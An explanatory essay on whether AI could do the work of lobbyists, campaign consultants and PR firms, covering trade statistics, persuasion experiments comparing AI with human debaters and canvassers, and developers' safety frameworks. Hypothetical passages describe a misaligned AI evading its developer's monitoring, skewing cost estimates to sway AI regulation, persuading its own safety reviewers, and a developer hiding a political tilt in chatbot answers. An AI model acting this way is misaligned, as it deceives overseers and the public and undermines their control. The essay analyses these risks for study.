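# Could AI Do the Work of Lobbyists, Campaign Consultants and Public Relations Firms, and What Influence Would That Give It?

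## What lobbyists, campaign consultants and public relations firms do

Lobbying means trying to influence the decisions of lawmakers or regulators, usually for a paying client or employer. Political consulting is paid advice and services to election campaigns, such as strategy, message testing, targeting and voter contact. Public relations (PR) is the business of managing how people see an organisation or a person, largely through journalists and other third parties. The trades overlap considerably. Lobbyists bring in PR firms, campaign consultants take corporate clients between elections, and some large Washington firms sell all of these services.

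People in these jobs spend much of the day reading and writing, which AI systems already do well and cheaply, and much of it on the phone with people who have known them for years. An AI that could do these jobs might do them for a client, or it might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. In either case, its influence would depend partly on how much of the work is reading and writing.

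### One clause in one bill

Suppose a company makes electric water heaters. A committee of the US House of Representatives is considering an energy bill with a clause that would require manufacturers to stock spare parts for every model for fifteen years. The company estimates this would cost it $40 million and wants the clause removed. In six weeks the committee will hold its markup, the session at which members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it forward.

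The company's lobbyist starts by reading to find out who put the clause in and why, because a clause the committee chair promised to a consumer group is much harder to remove than one a junior aide copied from a state law. By the end of the first week she has a one-page memo on the cost, a list of committee members with heater factories in their districts, and substitute wording in case she can't get the clause deleted. Then she makes calls. An aide she worked with ten years ago agrees to meet her for twenty minutes on Thursday, and she brings the company's chief engineer. The aide tells them that the bill's sponsor will not drop the clause but might accept seven years.

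She spends much of the second week breaking this to the client. In the third, she tries to persuade a trade association and a rival manufacturer to take a common position, which is difficult because the rival already stocks parts for ten years and likes the clause. She also goes to a fundraising breakfast for a committee member. At the end of the quarter, her firm files a report on the client under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. According to the Washington Examiner's *The New Golden Age of lobbying*, such a report includes the lobbyists' names, the issues, the agencies or houses of Congress they lobbied, and the fee.

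She needed *access* as well as the memo to get into the room on Thursday. Access is the ability to get a decision-maker's time and attention. She had it because of a *relationship*, a history of dealings that makes each party more willing to listen to and help the other. She also has a *reputation*, which means the aide expects her figures to be sound because her earlier ones were. If the $40 million figure turns out to be inflated, she will lose some of that reputation, and her next client will lose some of the benefit of it.

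The PR firm tries to influence the people around the committee. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Public Relations Specialists*, PR specialists get the media to cover a story instead of buying space for it, as advertisers do. So the firm writes a press release about what the clause would do to heater prices and pitches it to a trade reporter and to the newspaper in the chair's home district. It finds a plumber willing to put his name to an opinion article and rehearses the chief executive for an interview. When a reporter calls to ask why the company stopped selling parts for a five-year-old model, the firm has to answer by the reporter's deadline.

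That last job matters more than it may seem. O*NET OnLine's *Public Relations Specialists*, an entry in the US Labor Department's database of occupations, scores each task for importance out of 100. Responding to media requests scores highest, at 89. Writing press releases scores 85, and maintaining cooperative relationships with community, consumer and other interest groups scores 81. Among the workers surveyed, 95 percent used e-mail every day, 86 percent talked on the telephone every day and 82 percent had face-to-face discussions every day, though some of those discussions were presumably with colleagues.

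A campaign consultant usually works for politicians, helping them run successful election campaigns, according to a University of Arizona careers guide (2024). According to the guide *What Are the Different Roles on a Political Campaign?*, campaigns hire consultants when their staff and volunteers lack the time or expertise, or when a consultant costs less than additional staff. A general consultant helps write the campaign's strategy and then guides the campaign through its big moments. Others do much narrower work. Vault, a careers publisher, describes consultants whom a campaign hires only to produce one advertisement or come up with one quotable line.

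A company fighting a clause can buy the same skills. The consultant polls the districts of four undecided committee members and tests whether voters respond better to an argument about prices or one about jobs. He draws up a list of 30,000 households likely to care and sends them texts and online advertisements asking them to ring their representative. This is *grassroots lobbying*, getting members of the public to contact officials in support of a position. If he hides the company's role or invents the callers, it becomes *astroturfing*, making an organised, paid campaign look like spontaneous public support. If he ran the last campaign of one of the four members, he can also sell the company his knowledge of whom that member listens to.

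### Ten tasks

The table below breaks the water-heater job into tasks and roughly classifies each by how much worse the result would be if a competent stranger supplied the same words or analysis. A task is mostly text or data if the result would be about the same, and depends on who performs it if the result would be much worse.

| Task | In the water-heater case | Mostly text, or dependent on the performer? |
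|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and research | Reading the bill, tracing the clause to its source, following the press | Mostly text |
| Drafting | The memo, the substitute wording, the press release | Mostly text |
| Choosing targets | Picking four undecided members and 30,000 households | Mostly text and data |
| Predicting which message works | Polling, and testing prices against jobs | Mostly text and data |
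| Delivering it | Texts to voters; the conversation with the aide | Mixed: text for voters, performer for officials |
| Getting a meeting | Twenty minutes on Thursday | Performer |
| Vouching for a client | Standing behind the $40 million estimate | Performer |
| Raising money | Fundraising e-mails; the breakfast | Mixed: text for small donors, performer for large ones |
| Holding a coalition together | Keeping the rival manufacturer on side | Performer |
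| Answering for mistakes | Explaining a wrong figure to the aide or the reporter | Performer |

These markings are judgements, and someone who has done the work could reasonably disagree with a few of them. Choosing targets, for instance, can depend on personal trust as well as data. The most useful fact in this case, that the sponsor would accept seven years, appeared in no document and came out only because the aide told someone she trusted.

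The share of rows that are text tasks, about half, is a poor measure of how much of the job a machine good at text could do. The lobbyist may spend thirty hours reading and drafting for one short meeting, so text tasks take up most of her time. But if meetings are scarce, making memos faster to write changes little, because every other company's lobbyist can write them faster too and the aide has no more time to meet.

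Economists disagree about which of these things clients pay for. Recent news from Washington fits the view that they pay for connections. Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* reported that a firm with ties to President Trump rose to the top of the revenue rankings for 2025. LegiStorm's *congress and state legislatures 2025 in review* counted 755 former congressional employees who registered as lobbyists in 2025, over 45 percent more than the year before. Neither fact settles the dispute. Former staff know people, but they also know procedure and policy, which an outsider could in principle learn by reading.

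### How large the trades are

Lobbying is the best documented of the three trades, because US law requires disclosure. Bloomberg Government put federal lobbying spending in 2025 at about $5.3 billion. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, counted slightly less, though its total also passed $5 billion for the first time. The Hilltop (2026) notes that both counts showed the largest yearly rise since quarterly disclosure began. In 2025, 15,768 organisations reported lobbying, up from 14,061 in 2024, and they spent an average of roughly $320,000 each. The number of registered lobbyists grew more slowly, by about 5 percent. An estimated 11,656 registered lobbyists were active in 2018, a small number for the money involved. The spending totals exclude lobbying in state capitals. They also exclude most of what the consultant did in the water-heater case, because the Act covers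 contact with officials and the preparation for it, but not appeals to the public.

PR employs far more people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 314,500 jobs for public relations specialists in 2025, with median pay of $74,750. It expects the number of jobs to grow 2 percent by 2035, against 3 percent for all occupations, and says AI may soften demand. Most of these people have little to do with bills or elections. Schools, colleges and other educational services are the largest group of employers, with 14 percent of the jobs. Only 12 percent, or about 38,000, are in advertising, PR and related firms.

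The 314,500 figure includes lobbyists, because the US occupational classification has no separate code for them and counts them as public relations specialists. A copy of the definitions from the Alabama Department of Labor, in slightly older wording than today's, lists "Lobbyist" as the first example of the occupation. A search for "lobbyist" in O*NET OnLine's *Occupation Keyword Search* also puts public relations specialists first. Official statistics that use this classification therefore have no wage or employment figure for lobbyists alone.

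Business classifications group the trades together even more than job classifications do. The North American industry code for public relations agencies also covers lobbying and political consulting, according to Ask Kodiak's copy of the 2022 edition, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Public relations services* uses the same grouping. IBISWorld, a market research company, estimates US revenue under the combined code at $25.5 billion for 2026. Subtracting the $5 billion spent on lobbying would not give the revenue from PR and consulting, because the lobbying total includes what companies spend on their own in-house lobbyists, which is not revenue for any firm.

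Political consulting is the trade whose size is hardest to estimate. The combined code doesn't separate it from other businesses. Federal campaigns must report their payments to consultants, but those payments often include the cost of advertising time that consultants buy for the campaign. A consultant who appears to have earned $10 million may have passed most of it on to television stations.

### How researchers measure persuasion

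Much of the evidence on AI and influence comes from experiments that use *random assignment*. Suppose the consultant wants to know whether his argument against the clause works. A computer decides by chance who receives the persuasive material and who goes into a *comparison group*, which receives nothing or something unrelated. With enough people, chance makes the groups nearly alike in age, party and everything else, so a clear difference afterwards most likely comes from the material. Just asking people who saw the advertisement would not help much, because anyone who noticed an advertisement about spare parts for water heaters probably had an opinion already.

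Suppose 2,000 adults take part. Half chat with an AI system that argues against the clause, and the other half chat with the same system about gardening. Afterwards, 46 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second oppose the clause. The *persuasion effect* is the difference in average outcome between people exposed to persuasion and the comparison group, so here it is 6 percentage points. The 40 percent is subtracted because about that share of the first group would have opposed the clause anyway. The 6 points is an estimate, and with groups of this size its 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 2 points to about 10.

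Many experiments instead measure agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 and report how far the average moved. A shift of 6 points could mean that everyone moved slightly or that a few people moved a long way, so it does not mean that 6 people in every hundred changed sides.

An *attitude outcome* is what people say they think after persuasion, which takes little effort to report. A *behavioural outcome* is something they do, such as signing a petition or donating. Suppose each participant also gets a button that sends a message to their representative, and 30 of the thousand who heard the argument press it, compared with 25 of the thousand in the gardening group. That is an effect of half a percentage point, with an interval from about −1 to +2, so it can't be distinguished from zero. The committee's staff would see only the messages, so an experiment can find a solid effect on opinion without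 showing whether any official would notice.

Comparing an AI's attempt to persuade people with a chat about gardening shows whether the AI persuades at all. To find out whether it could replace a consultant, researchers have to compare it with a message or conversation from a skilled human, which is a harder test to pass. Timing also matters, because an effect measured five minutes after a chat may have faded by the week of the vote.

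Good studies also use *preregistration*, which means the researchers publish their hypotheses, sample size and method of analysis before they see the results. Without it, a team could measure twenty outcomes and report only the one that was statistically significant. At the usual threshold, about one in twenty will be significant by chance even when there is no real effect.

Influence depends on both the effect per person and *reach*, the number of people who take in a message or enter a conversation. A congressional district holds roughly 760,000 people. If 5,000 of them have the chat and the 6-point effect holds up outside the experiment, the company has gained 300 opponents of the clause. Experimenters usually pay participants for their attention, while a campaign has to win the attention of people who would rather be doing something else.

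The design works best on large numbers of strangers, so it suits the text side of the table. It is harder to use on lawmakers because there are so few of them. If an experimenter split a committee of fifty in half at random and sent lobbyists to one half, the lobbying would have to shift support by about 28 percentage points for the result to stand out clearly from chance. An experimenter also cannot assign anyone a ten-year acquaintance with an aide.

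## The argument that doing these jobs would give an AI political power

Persuasion overlaps with ordinary paid work, though writers on AI safety often list it as a separate danger. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), an influential book about machines more capable than people, describes six abilities that could help an AI gain power. Two of them are economic productivity, meaning skill at paid intellectual work, and social manipulation, which would help an AI recruit human supporters and persuade governments. Lobbyists are paid to persuade governments, and campaign consultants and PR firms are paid to recruit supporters. An AI that could do nearly all paid intellectual work could therefore do a good deal of social manipulation too, even if nobody had trained it for that.

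The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Influencing policy and recruiting public support are paid occupations.
2. An AI that can do most paid work can do these occupations.
3. Anyone who has such an AI can copy it cheaply.
4. Copies that do the work will have the influence that goes with it, or will give that influence to whoever directs them.
5. Therefore, an AI able to do most paid work already has an ability that people usually list as a separate danger.

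Premise 4 is the most doubtful, but the first three also need some qualification.

### Paid work, "most" work and cheap copies

The fact that clients pay people to influence policy shows only that they want influence, and they may get less of it than they pay for. Some influence also doesn't come from labour. The committee members with water-heater factories in their districts listen to the company because it employs their voters, and neither a human nor an AI lobbyist can provide those jobs.

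The word "most" leaves a gap in the second premise. Registered lobbyists make up fewer than one in ten thousand US workers, so an AI could do 99 percent of the country's jobs and still be bad at lobbying. The argument therefore has to show that lobbying resembles the other jobs. Much of it does. Researching a clause is like legal research, and picking 30,000 households to target is like marketing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI is already more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers in text conversations with strangers. But getting a meeting or vouching for a client is more like senior sales or diplomacy, where trust in a particular person is part of what the client is buying.

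AI may also become good at different parts of the job at different times. A developer can train a model on millions of ten-minute conversations and measure people's opinions after each one. A lobbying campaign lasts for weeks or years and ends in a single vote that many other things also affect, so a developer gets very little training data from it. AI could therefore be excellent at texting the 30,000 households long before it could run the whole six-week effort.

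The premise that AI systems can be copied cheaply has the most direct support. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that human expertise takes years of training, while copying an AI system takes only computing resources. But making more copies of an AI lobbyist does not create more relationships with legislators and their staff. A thousand copies could read every bill in all fifty state legislatures in a morning, but if a legislative aide had twenty minutes to meet with them, they would have to share those twenty minutes. They would probably share a reputation too. If one copy gave the aide an inflated figure, she would have reason to doubt all of them, whereas a human lobbyist who did this would mostly damage her own firm.

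### From doing the work to having the influence

Washington's registered lobbyists are skilled and well connected, but as a group they have little political power of their own, except where they share an interest in keeping lobbying legal. They work for clients who want opposing things, and most of the influence they produce belongs to those clients. An AI that did all their jobs would be in the same position unless its copies shared an aim and pursued it across their work for different clients. Testing the AI's skill at lobbying can't show whether its copies share such an aim.

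Skill may also produce less influence than expected. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose own experiments show large effects, caution that existing attitudes and limited attention have always made it hard to change many people's opinions for long. They add that an AI may be unable to reach the people it is supposed to persuade, because messaging services and other platforms check who their users are. Evolution should also have made people resistant, since those whom any stranger could talk into acting against their own interests would have done badly. A short chat with someone untrusted should therefore rarely change anything important. Friends and spouses have more influence partly because they have had more time, and an assistant that someone has consulted every day for years would be closer to a friend than to a stranger in this respect.

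Money is a second route to influence. Suppose AI never learns to handle a lobbyist's meetings with aides but does much of the other work in the economy. US output is about $30 trillion a year. A company whose AI did 1 percent of that work at today's prices would take in $300 billion, more than fifty times what all clients now spend on federal lobbying. Prices would fall if AI did the work, so the company would take in less than that, but it could still hire many human lobbyists who already know the aides. It would have to disclose this, and some lobbyists would refuse. Even so, the money makes the fourth premise much more plausible for whoever owns the AI.

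Kulveit and colleagues make this route part of a larger argument that governments and economies serve people reasonably well in part because they need people as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, that need weakens. Companies that profit from the replacement will then have the money and the motive to influence policy and public opinion in favour of further replacement, which will bring them more money. The paper's historical example is the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its wealth to influence governments and culture. Kulveit and colleagues think this process could leave people permanently unable to influence what happens to them, even if no AI plots to bring that about.

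That prediction is about a whole civilisation, and lobbying is only one part of it. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of this kind of scenario, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. They also assume that governments will do little in the meantime. The tobacco example could also count against the theory, because governments eventually taxed and restricted cigarettes heavily despite the lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably answer that those governments still depended on their citizens.

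### Searching for small changes to bills

The most detailed account of how AI could strengthen lobbying concerns *microlegislation*, a term the political scientist Amy McKay coined for small pieces of proposed law that serve narrow interests, sometimes in ways that are hard to see. *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, by Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier on Schneier on Security, gives the example of a 2013 Massachusetts bill to restrict the commercial use of schoolchildren's data. Privacy advocates liked the bill, but it came from Microsoft's lobbyists, who wanted to keep Google Docs out of classrooms.

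In the water-heater bill, the company might want to change "every model" to "every model in current production". The company could then stop stocking parts for a heater as soon as it stopped making that model. That would remove most of the clause's effect, even though the change looks like a clarification. Sanders and Schneier think AI could find such changes automatically, in three stages.

First, a language model trained on past amendments writes thousands of possible changes to the clause. It also predicts whether a human reader would notice that each change matters, since a change is more likely to pass unopposed if nobody notices its importance.

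Next, an economic model estimates each change's value to the client. The "current production" wording might save $36 million of the $40 million. The developer can feed these estimates back into the first stage as a *reward function*, a score used to train the system to propose higher-scoring changes.

The last stage works out how to get the amendment adopted. It treats lawmakers, lobbyists, agencies and outside groups as points in a network, linked by contacts and contributions. It estimates from past cases, for instance, how likely a donation of a given size is to change a legislator's vote on an amendment. For the heater company, it might recommend having a member whose district has a factory offer the wording in a package of technical corrections.

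Part of the evidence for the last stage comes from McKay, who studied 564 amendments that the Senate Finance Committee considered for Obamacare in 2009, along with the positions and campaign contributions of 866 lobbying groups. She found that some lobbyists' comments had turned directly into amendments, and that groups' contributions to particular senators were associated with a higher chance that the amendments would pass. Patterns like these can help a computer predict outcomes, although 564 amendments to one law are a small sample to learn from. They are weaker evidence of what would happen if a client gave more, because groups may give to senators who already agree with them.

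Estimating the financial effect of legal wording was the hardest stage when Sanders and Schneier wrote, and they called parts of it an open challenge. They also left access and financing to humans, so they expected AI to help mainly those who were already rich and influential. The largest change they foresaw was in scale. A client who now lobbies in Washington or in one state could look for useful wording in dozens of state and local legislatures, where a seat costs tens of thousands of dollars to win and a single donor matters more.

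### Client, developer or the AI itself

What an AI would need in order to turn this work into power depends on whom it serves.

**An AI serving a client** needs the least of its own, because the client supplies the aim, the money and usually a person who can go to the meeting. The AI makes the research, drafting and voter contact cheaper. The added influence goes to the heater company, not the AI. This is the existing problem of money in politics on a larger scale, and existing remedies such as disclosure still apply.

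The client does have to keep checking the work. In *Large Language Models as Lobbyists*, Nay warned in 2023 of a "slow creep of less and less human oversight" over AI's policy assessments and its letters to officials. Nay had a language model decide which bills mattered to which companies and then write to the sponsors. One letter, on behalf of the drug company Alkermes, supported a bill that would make Medicare negotiate drug prices. Alkermes may have wanted this, but drug companies seldom ask the government to bargain their prices down. The model dates from 2022, and newer ones make fewer such mistakes. Still, if nobody at Alkermes had read the letter before it went out, the sponsor would have thought the company supported the bill when it might not have.

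Nay's larger worry is that many such letters could push policy away from what citizens want, even if no AI has a goal of its own. This would also matter for AI safety. Nay thinks AI systems should learn from law because it is the best democratic record of what people value, and that record becomes less reliable if AI helps write it.

**An AI serving its developer** starts with a much larger audience. AI companies are clients themselves and already lobby heavily. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites a report by the advocacy group Public Citizen that one in four federal lobbyists now works on AI. A developer can also use its best models for lobbying before anyone else has them.

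But unlike other clients, a developer also influences how its models answer everybody else. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. If 50 million voters asked a chatbot about a bill to regulate AI, and a slight tilt in the answers changed the minds of half a percent of them, the developer would have swayed 250,000 people without buying advertisements or canvassing door to door. This would work only if the tilt stayed hidden or the public didn't mind it, and if the developer's own employees went along with it. Outsiders could look for the tilt by asking several companies' models the same questions.

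**A misaligned AI seeking support for itself** has to meet the most conditions. It needs an aim, such as weaker oversight or fewer limits on how many copies can run, that persists across separate conversations and copies. It has to act on that aim without its developer's monitoring catching it. It also has to use someone else's political access, because lobbying openly for itself would attract the attention it wants to avoid.

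An AI might gain political power by doing its ordinary work slightly wrong. Imagine that 400 companies use the same model to estimate what an AI safety bill would cost them, and the model makes every estimate 15 percent too high. No company would notice an error of that size in its own memo, but the staff of the committee considering the bill would receive 400 inflated estimates from apparently independent sources. The AI would need no relationships of its own, because each company's lobbyist would deliver the memo to people who trusted her.

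A misaligned AI could also try to persuade a much smaller audience, the people who audit it, as Hackenburg and colleagues mention. Convincing a dozen safety reviewers that a model is safe to release might be worth more to it than moving public opinion by a percentage point, and the reviewers have to talk to it anyway. But they know they are talking to an AI, and they can check its claims against tests and records of its behaviour.

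### Would rivals cancel each other out?

The main reply to this argument is that everyone will have the same tools. If the heater company's AI writes a better memo, so will the rival manufacturer's. If one side hides three words in an amendment, the other side's AI will find them.

Economists often describe contests of this kind with a formula named after Gordon Tullock, in which each side's chance of winning is its effort divided by the total effort. If the company puts in 2 units of effort to remove the clause and the rival puts in 1 unit to keep it, the company's chance of winning is 2/(2 + 1), or 67 percent. If AI makes both of them ten times as effective, the company's chance is 20/(20 + 10), which is still 67 percent. Both sides have produced far more lobbying, which may add to the aide's workload, but neither side's chance of winning has changed.

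The result depends on both sides gaining equally. If only the company has the AI, its chance rises to 20/(20 + 1), or 95 percent. Hackenburg and colleagues think the best systems may go first to those who already have the most resources, such as large corporations, political campaigns and states.

They also point out that equal access among users would not make the contest even, because suppliers decide which positions their models will argue for. Suppose both manufacturers subscribe to the same model at the same price, but its developer has trained it not to argue for new burdens on business. The rival is back to 1 unit, and the company's chance is again 95 percent. The developer has largely decided the contest, possibly without knowing about the dispute over water heaters.

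A shared model creates another problem if it is misaligned, because competition between the two sides does not cancel out an error they both make. If the company and its rival both rely on a model that overstates the cost of AI regulation, neither will correct the other. Using models from different developers would help, as long as the models did not share the same fault.

Many contests also have nobody on one side. Households that would like to repair their heaters in twelve years' time are not lobbying, so multiplying everyone's effort by ten would not help them. But cheap AI might help the weaker side by letting new groups join. If a consumer group added 10 units of effort to the rival's 10, the company's chance would fall to 20/(20 + 10 + 10), or 50 percent. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this possibility for small charities, activists and ordinary citizens, as does Nay. Nay adds that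 campaign donations arguably have more influence than anything a language model can write, and AI does not make donations any cheaper.

So the reply works best when well-matched opponents use different models and are watching the same clause. It works poorly for amendments that few people notice and for groups that aren't organised, where microlegislation would do most of its damage. Even between well-matched opponents, it doesn't address one of the worries in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which is that if a company's rival hands its lobbying to an AI, the company has to do the same or lose, and both end up depending on systems that neither can fully check.

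### Persuasion in developers' safety frameworks

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. The developers have disagreed about whether to include persuasion among those abilities.

OpenAI's first framework, a trial version from 2023, did track persuasion as one of four kinds of risk. The others were cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI rated each from low to critical. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had also said it would not release any model that presented more than a medium risk.

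In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories of risk it tracks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. "Net new" means that nobody could have caused the harm on that scale, or at that cost, with the tools of 2021. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of the problems it raises needed society-wide solutions.

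A single lobbying campaign falls short of that definition. The heater clause is worth $40 million, thousands of times too little. The cumulative effect of many campaigns is harder to rule out. It could be net new, since the criterion includes cost and copying makes the work much cheaper. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, it could also be impossible to remedy. But it would build up over years, and a company deciding whether to release one model next month would struggle to measure that model's share of it. According to Fortune, some experts welcomed the new framework's clearer categories, while others had concerns about the framework.

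OpenAI still deals with persuasion, which *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved to other policies: the Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave; restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations of misuse. These are mostly rules for customers, so they address the case of an AI serving a client but do not limit what a developer does with its own models. The case of a misaligned AI comes up elsewhere in the framework, in research categories that include deceiving overseers and "social engineering" (tricking people into giving access or information).

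Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could use it to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations so systematically and substantially that severe harm could reasonably be expected. The category covers misuse, and the framework treats misaligned models separately. Ordinary lobbying would probably not count, however effective, because the threshold also requires severe harm.

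Persuasion returned to OpenAI's published risk categories in 2026, partly because of new laws. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document to show how the company meets California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The EU code requires developers to assess harmful manipulation, and the new framework lists it as a key risk alongside cybersecurity, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. In August, after a security incident and signs that a forthcoming model had reached OpenAI's critical threshold for cyberattacks, the company promised to revise the Preparedness Framework too, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The planned changes concern monitoring, alignment and security, and the announcement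 does not mention persuasion.

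## Experiments on changing opinions: AI against human persuaders

*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared eight American political consultants with GPT-4 in late 2023, when it was one of the most capable models. The consultants wrote 18 short messages for or against vaccine mandates, deportations and the idea that US elections are rigged, and GPT-4 argued the same positions. In a test with nearly 5,000 Americans, GPT-4's messages moved readers 2 to 3 points further on a 100-point scale than the consultants' did. But GPT-4 was clearly ahead only on the right-leaning positions, and all eight consultants were Democrats, so they may just have been bad at arguing for things they opposed.

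A finished campaign advertisement probably represents professional work better than a paragraph written for a survey. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla, Le and others compared chatbots with 30- to 60-second advertisements. They found no evidence that the chatbots were more persuasive, even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a recent model.

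Newer models did better. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested four of them on about 13,000 people in August 2025. A video advertisement arguing that immigrants in the country illegally should qualify for the lower college fees that state residents pay raised support by 13.5 percentage points compared with a placebo group. Chatting with an AI raised it by 20.3 points. On a second issue, opposition to a $15 federal minimum wage, the AI's effect was 13.6 points and the advertisement's about 5.9. The 5.9 figure is less reliable because the video failed to display, so the researchers adapted an estimate from their earlier study.

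In a typical chat the AI wrote about 600 words, which take longer to read than an advertisement takes to watch, so some of its advantage may come from the extra time people spent with it. That might not matter to a campaign choosing between chats and advertisements, provided it could get people to chat.

In November 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment in which each AI argued against whatever the participant already believed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 with 15.6, Gemini 3 with 14.7 and Grok 4 with 11.8. These figures are based on the share of people who came to agree with a position, whereas most of the other experiments report average shifts on a 100-point scale.

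### Live conversations with skilled people

In the first three studies of their 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with skilled human persuaders in live conversations, which, unlike advertisements, let the persuader answer questions. Both spoke to people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy, from 0 to 100. Software then randomly matched each participant with a human persuader, an AI persuader or, for comparison, an AI that chatted about something non-political.

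The two sides took turns typing. A typical conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes, and the participant then rated the position again. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to argue by providing information. In all, 4,055 people took part in 16,088 conversations.

The first human opponents were 132 ordinary Prolific workers. To find better ones, the researchers ran a three-week knockout tournament with 1,154 people and invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten positions that everyone would argue, picking the ones they expected to argue best. In the third study, 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising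 firm. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations with the public.

The pay was high for such experiments. Everyone except the ordinary workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus of about £8 per conversation, which increased as they came closer to matching the AI.

| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points (95% interval) |
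|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific workers | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | £24 | 3 hours of tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | £30 | 8 hours of research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The debaters were almost twice as persuasive as the ordinary workers, so skill matters among humans. The AI's effect was about 13 points, which put it further ahead of the debaters than the debaters were ahead of the ordinary workers. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group.

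The canvassers' experience only partly matched this task, so their result needs some care. They were experienced at talking to strangers, but they worked for a fundraising firm, and asking for a donation is different from changing someone's view of a policy. They were also used to talking, and here they had to type. The debaters are a closer match, although they normally try to impress judges, not the person who disagrees with them.

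An average could hide a few people who are as good as the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for such people in the first two studies and found none. The best individual, a debater with extra coaching, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's in those studies. Each person held only about 8 to 25 conversations, too few to measure an individual well, so the researchers' method pulls individual estimates towards the group's average. Without that correction, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI's. If all of these people had been as good as the AI, about 16 estimates would have been significantly higher by chance alone.

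The lead also held on all ten issues, ranging from 3.0 to 9.6 points. It was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue beforehand and 5.4 among those who knew more.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

In their second study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters a chance to improve by studying the AI, as board game players have done with programs that beat them. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters could argue with the AI, read its instructions and see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion. They could also pick any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written there.

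When the debaters tried again on the same issues, they wrote messages that were 19 percent longer and made about 50 percent more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to +2.5, so the coaching may have had no effect on persuasion. They were still 4.1 points behind the AI in the same study.

In the other part of the study, the researchers made some AI persuaders wait about as long as a debater before replying and write messages of about the same length. In the first study, the AI had replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The new limits removed the AI's lead over the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and an interval from −1.7 to +1.6.

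The AI's advantage came from how much it could write in the time allowed. Word for word, it was no more persuasive than a very good human, at least in this format. Telling debaters to write like the AI could give them only limited help, because a person can't type 294 words in a second.

This offers human persuaders only limited reassurance, because a campaign has no reason to slow its AI down. Even an AI that was only as persuasive as a human would have a commercial advantage, because it can hold thousands of conversations at once. The consultant in the water-heater case would need 7,000 hours of human labor to hold a 14-minute conversation with someone in each of his 30,000 households.

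But the chat software also slowed the humans down. It blocked pasting to keep them from using AI, and it stopped them from typing while they waited for a reply. A professional who texts voters all day would normally have answers to common questions ready to send. With similar material, a debater could perhaps also have sent 294 words in a few seconds. The experiments show that speed and length matter, but they may overstate how far behind the AI a well-prepared human would be.

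### Does the number of claims explain it?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI used its extra words mainly to make more factual claims. They measured *claim density*, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. "The clause would add $60 to the price of a heater" would count as one claim, but "the clause is unfair" would not. The unconstrained AI made about 37 claims per conversation, and the slowed one about 12.

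Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims they made (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how far opinions moved. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between AI and humans. Participants' ratings were also consistent with this. Slowing the AI lowered its ratings for strength of argument and for how much people learned by about 12 points each, but lowered its ratings for making people feel understood by only about 7.

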